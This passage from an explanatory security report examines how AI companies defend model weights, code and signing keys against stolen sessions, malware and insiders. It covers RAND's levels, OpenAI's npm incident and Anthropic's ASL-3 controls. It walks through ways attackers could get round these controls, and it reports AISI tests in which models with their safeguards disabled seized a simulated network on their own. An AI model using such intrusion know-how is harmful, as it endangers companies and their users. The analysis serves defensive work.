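Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization, which means letting each person open only what their own work requires. A thief with one session would then get one project's methods instead of the whole company's. But researchers would also see less of each other's work, and many of them presumably get ideas that way. Even the strictest versions, with isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and limits on travel and communication, would not fully prevent an employee from saying too much at a conference. The experts in the study rated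 human leaks of this kind as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

An intruder could use signing keys to make malware look like the company's own software. Cloud and build credentials are useful mainly for reaching other systems. For example, a build system may be able to put new code on the servers that run the models. Those servers need the weights, so an intruder who could change that code might reach the weights without requesting access to them.

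| Target | Typical size | Who needs it for daily work |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Terabytes | Many people use the model, but few need to copy the file |
| Source code | Megabytes to gigabytes | Most engineers |
| Research methods | A few lines to a few pages | Researchers and the engineers who work with them |
| Signing keys | A few kilobytes | The system that releases software |
| Cloud and build credentials | Usually under a few kilobytes each | Automated jobs and some engineers |

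### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers a company at each level could probably stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them. One group of methods uses a real user's credentials, which RAND says include cookies, passwords and encryption keys.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections it adds |
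|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Single sign-on, and a second factor such as a text message or an app |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Hardware security keys for sensitive access to the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Approval by several people, restricted programs for using the weights, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits, built into hardware, on how fast data can leave the weight store, and four independent layers |
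| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, and eight independent layers |

In RAND's framework, hardware keys appear at SL2, which doesn't cover threats from employees. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that companies assume an attacker has unexpected access, and it notes that measures against disloyal employees also work against outsiders who pose as employees. A thief with an engineer's session is such an outsider. The framework therefore implies that a company worried about stolen sessions needs many of the protections it would need against a dishonest engineer.

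The levels are based on expert judgement rather than measurement. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the two highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Two infected devices at OpenAI

On 13 May 2026 OpenAI disclosed an intrusion that began on two employees' devices, which had downloaded a malicious package connected with TanStack, a popular set of open-source code libraries. The package was part of the wave of npm attacks that also reached Nx, whose poisoned extension later led to the GitHub breach.

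OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open. The activity matched the malware's known behaviour of searching for credentials. OpenAI confirmed that the attack had copied "limited credential material" out of the repositories, but no other information or code.

OpenAI isolated the devices and the employees' accounts, and cancelled user sessions. It then replaced every credential in the affected repositories, temporarily restricted the deployment of new code, and hired an outside forensics company.

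The same repositories contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, Macs and iPhones. OpenAI also lists its Android signing keys as affected. It does not say whether the attackers copied any of these keys, and describes replacing them as a precaution.

Windows and iPhone users did not have to do anything, but Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June. OpenAI waited until then to cancel the old Mac certificate because cancelling it could stop people from installing apps signed with it or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, it worked to block new notarization with that certificate. Notarization is a check Apple makes before an app's release, and macOS by default refuses to open an app without it, though users can override this. HashiCorp faced the same choice after the CircleCI breach and waited 110 days. OpenAI's 30-day wait seems reasonable,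 since a thief with the key would still have had to persuade each victim to ignore a warning.

OpenAI reported no evidence that:

- anyone had reached its customers' data
- the attack had compromised its production systems or intellectual property
- anyone had altered its software, or signed malware with its certificates
- anyone had misused the stolen credentials or returned to its systems

These findings are somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had outside help and reviewed every earlier notarization under the old certificates. But OpenAI published them only two days after the malware reached Nx, and a thief can keep a credential for weeks before using it. Replacing all the credentials in the affected repositories was therefore a better safeguard than the lack of evidence of misuse, as long as OpenAI didn't miss any.

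OpenAI's source code seems to have escaped theft because the malware targeted something else. The malware had access to internal repositories, and a person with that access could have copied the code, as GitHub's intruder did.

OpenAI had already started to deploy a defence against this kind of attack after an earlier incident involving Axios, another open-source library. One part was a setting called minimumReleaseAge, which makes the program that downloads packages reject any version published too recently. This gives other people time to discover malware, though it can delay urgent fixes. OpenAI was introducing the new settings in stages, and the two devices did not have them yet. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download.

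Hardware keys, device binding and short sessions would probably have helped much less, because the malware was already on the employees' devices. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone replayed a session from another device. A configuration file setting would have stopped the attack earlier than any of these three measures.

### What AI companies disclose about their defences

In May 2025, Anthropic activated a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) because it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is an unusually detailed public account of its defences. It describes some of the more than 100 new security controls, including three that are directly relevant to a stolen session.

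The first, endpoint software control, checks each program opened on an employee's computer against a list of approved programs and blocks any that are not on the list.

Anthropic also requires two-party authorization for access to model weights. The employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period. Someone with only a copied cookie would fail at the security key, and someone who got past it would still have to convince a colleague.

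Egress bandwidth controls limit how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The table below shows why these controls work better for weights than for anything else. Its sizes and speeds are examples, since Anthropic gives no figures for its own limits.

| What the thief sends out | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 19 days | 6 months |
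| Source code of 500 megabytes | 4 seconds | 7 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Notes on a method, 20 kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

A transfer that takes weeks gives the company many chances to notice it, but no practical limit on transfer speed would delay the theft of a file as small as a research note. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some found them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely disrupt legitimate work. In 2025 Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time.

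Anthropic also uses hardware keys for login and enforces session timeouts, so it has at least two of the three defences. It mentions "device authorization controls" as well, but doesn't say whether it binds sessions to a key in each laptop.

All this is Anthropic's own account, although outside experts audited an early design and suggested important improvements. Anthropic wrote that it was still reducing the exceptions to its controls. OpenAI's two devices show why exceptions matter, since an attacker needs only one machine that a control has not reached.

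OpenAI's incident report mentions software that checks where new packages come from and stronger protection for the credentials in its build systems. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, began requiring employees to use hardware keys in 2017. That rule protects logins, but it doesn't show who can copy the company's model weights.

### The attackers Anthropic's standard left out

Anthropic designed the ASL-3 security standard to stop criminal groups, corporate spies, and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the protections. Until then,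 it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Suppose a criminal group takes over the laptop of an engineer who can request access to the weights. The standard covers the group, but the group now has the permissions of an employee whom the standard doesn't cover. Anthropic can stop the group only where it can tell the group from the engineer. One such point is when someone has to touch a hardware key, if the group is working remotely. Another is the second person's approval, if that person calls the engineer to ask about the request.

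Anthropic rewrote the policy behind the standard in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic (2026)). It also introduces a roadmap of nonbinding public safety goals. One goal was to start research into "unprecedented levels of information security", which Anthropic says it had done by 2 April. Version 3.3 followed on 26 May and mainly concerned other matters, such as the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

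Anthropic says it has kept improving its ASL-3 protections since 2025. It explained the rewrite partly by citing RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible", and argued that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. That is a fair reason not to promise SL5, but outsiders also have less to hold the company to when its goals are nonbinding.

### The argument that three defences are enough

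Suppose an AI company gives every engineer a hardware key, binds their sessions to their laptops, and ends those sessions quickly. For this to close the route from a stolen session to the company's secrets, four things would have to be true:

1. The intruder gets in by replaying a stolen token.
2. The company can bind that token to the engineer's laptop.
3. The intruder can't work from the laptop itself.
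4. No unprotected credential leads any further.

If all four were true, the stolen token would fail on the intruder's computer and the intruder would have nothing else to use.

Entry by a replayed token describes the CircleCI and Okta support breaches well. It fits the Vercel incident less well, because the intruder there probably used a token that another company held. It doesn't seem to fit the OpenAI incident, where the malware was on the employees' devices, or the LAPSUS$ attack through Okta's contractor.

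Replaying stolen tokens is also less necessary than past cases suggest. Attackers did it because it was easy and it worked. If it failed, an intruder who wanted one AI company's research would have a strong reason to try another method.

Browser sessions are easier to bind to a device than command-line credentials. An AI engineer may spend much of the day at the command line, starting training runs on remote machines, moving data between cloud stores and sending code to a repository, often with SSH keys and cloud tokens that Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) does not cover.

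An AI company can build many of its own tools, so it can realistically make its weight store accept connections only from laptops that prove they hold a key in their security chip. Binding sessions to laptops this way is harder for outside services, which may hold the source code, because the company can't impose it on a code store or cloud service that doesn't support it.

None of the three defences keeps an intruder off the laptop, since malware there can wait for the engineer to touch her key or log in again.

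Endpoint software control is a more direct answer. It would probably have blocked PTX-Player, the application CircleCI told its customers to look for, because companies had no obvious reason to approve it. It is weaker against the attacks of May 2026. Code from an npm package usually runs inside Node.js, which many developers need, and an editor extension runs inside the editor, so a check of only the main program would allow both. Engineers also write and run new programs all day, so a strict list of approved programs would stop them from working. Anthropic claims only that its list and its monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware".

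Packages and extensions therefore need a separate check. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to scan all incoming packages so that employees could download only secure ones. OpenAI's waiting period serves a similar purpose but takes less work and doesn't depend on a scanner recognising the malware. It fails, however, if nobody discovers the malware before the period ends.

An engineer's session can expose credentials that give access to other systems. OpenAI's repositories contained credentials and signing certificates, and the malware needed only the access that two employees already had.

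Some of the most powerful credentials exist for emergencies or legal reasons. Experts told RAND that even in well-protected systems, a few people, for instance in operations or the legal department, may have "break glass" access to all the relevant encryption keys. An intruder who took over one of their accounts could bypass several other defences at once.

A company can reduce this risk by keeping signing keys in hardware that doesn't let anyone copy them. It can also plant decoys, as Anthropic planned to do with fake model weights.

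### What the other controls add

The argument fails as it stands, but two-party authorization and limits on outgoing data make up for much of that failure for the model weights.

Suppose a criminal group has working malware on the laptop of an engineer who sometimes needs the weights. If the group requests access itself, it has to trick her into touching her security key, then give a plausible reason and get a colleague's approval. It could copy a reason from the company's bug tracker. The approval would be a real obstacle if her colleague checked with her in person, but a weak one if he approved several similar requests every day.

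The group could also wait until she made a genuine request. Once her colleague rightly approved it, the malware could act through her session, and two-party authorization would no longer help. Limits on outgoing data could still make it impossible to move terabytes before the permission expired. RAND's SL3 also requires people to use the weights through software that makes copying difficult. If an engineer only needs to test a model, neither she nor the malware would have a command for downloading it.

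An attacker could also change the code that runs with access to the weights. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive repositories, and every change there must be cryptographically signed. Malware on an engineer's laptop might be able to sign a change as that engineer, so review is the more important safeguard. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, mainly in less sensitive files. This makes it practical to review more changes, but an attacker who knew about it could try to make a harmful change look routine.

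These controls do little to protect source code and research methods, so an AI company that guards its weights well against criminals could still lose its methods through one engineer's laptop. An engineer reads code all day, and no colleague could approve every file she opened. A thief could also copy out a large repository in minutes over an ordinary connection. Compartmentalization would limit the loss to what the engineer could open, but it would not prevent the theft.

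Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might protect its weights at RAND's fourth level and its methods only at the second. This is a reasonable way to spend limited money if the weights are the more likely target, but methods look like the easier target for an attacker with a stolen session.

### State attackers

A state attacker can weaken every step of the argument, because it can spend more on each one and wait longer for results.

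An attacker may not need the engineer to install anything. A zero-day is a flaw in software that the maker doesn't know about, so no update fixes it. An attacker with a zero-day in an approved program could run code inside it, and a list of approved software would not necessarily stop this. RAND reports prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day. In one operation, attackers combined four to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company.

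States can also recruit or threaten employees. An engineer working for a foreign government would log in with her own key on her own laptop, and log in again whenever the company requires it, so all three defences would correctly confirm her identity. Two-party authorization and limits on outgoing data would still hinder her, but she would know how they work and which colleagues approve requests without asking questions.

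Some state attacks are simpler than this. If Microsoft is right that a North Korean group broke into CircleCI, that group needed only malware on one laptop and a stolen cookie. The three defences would make such an attack harder, and could force a state to use a zero-day or a spy it would rather save for something else.

RAND did not think standard products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. At SL5, stored weights would be on a network with no outside connection, so an engineer's ordinary session could not reach them. But a company that sells access to a model has to run it for customers over the internet, and RAND said doing this at SL5 needed more research. Researchers would also need another way to work with the weights, under supervision and with strict limits on what they could take out.

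### AI attackers

AI models could give less capable attackers some of the patience and skill of state hackers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had planted a way in. This makes the network a better test than a puzzle with a known solution.

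AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost as $168.

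AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not get the same attack just by asking for it. No defenders were watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The test therefore shows what a model can do inside a network when nobody interferes, but not whether it could break into an AI company from outside or go unnoticed there.

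The result is relevant because an intruder with a stolen session is also already inside. A person has to search the wiki, try each credential and work out which systems trust each other. Cloudflare's intruder took more than a week to reach the company's code repositories. A model that can do similar work in five hours could finish within a single 12-hour session. Shorter sessions might interrupt it, but it could start by looking for a longer-lasting credential.

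Tests on real software show that these abilities have limits. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated Elite. An AI attacker may therefore still struggle with the best-protected systems, such as a well-designed weight store, but have much less trouble with a credential that someone left in a repository.

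In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly through basic methods, including exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since seen "a marked rise" in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new.

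A forgotten key in one of thousands of repositories used to be somewhat protected because an intruder might not have had time to find it. A model that costs a few hundred dollars to run can now search them all, which makes it more urgent for an AI company to find and remove old credentials.
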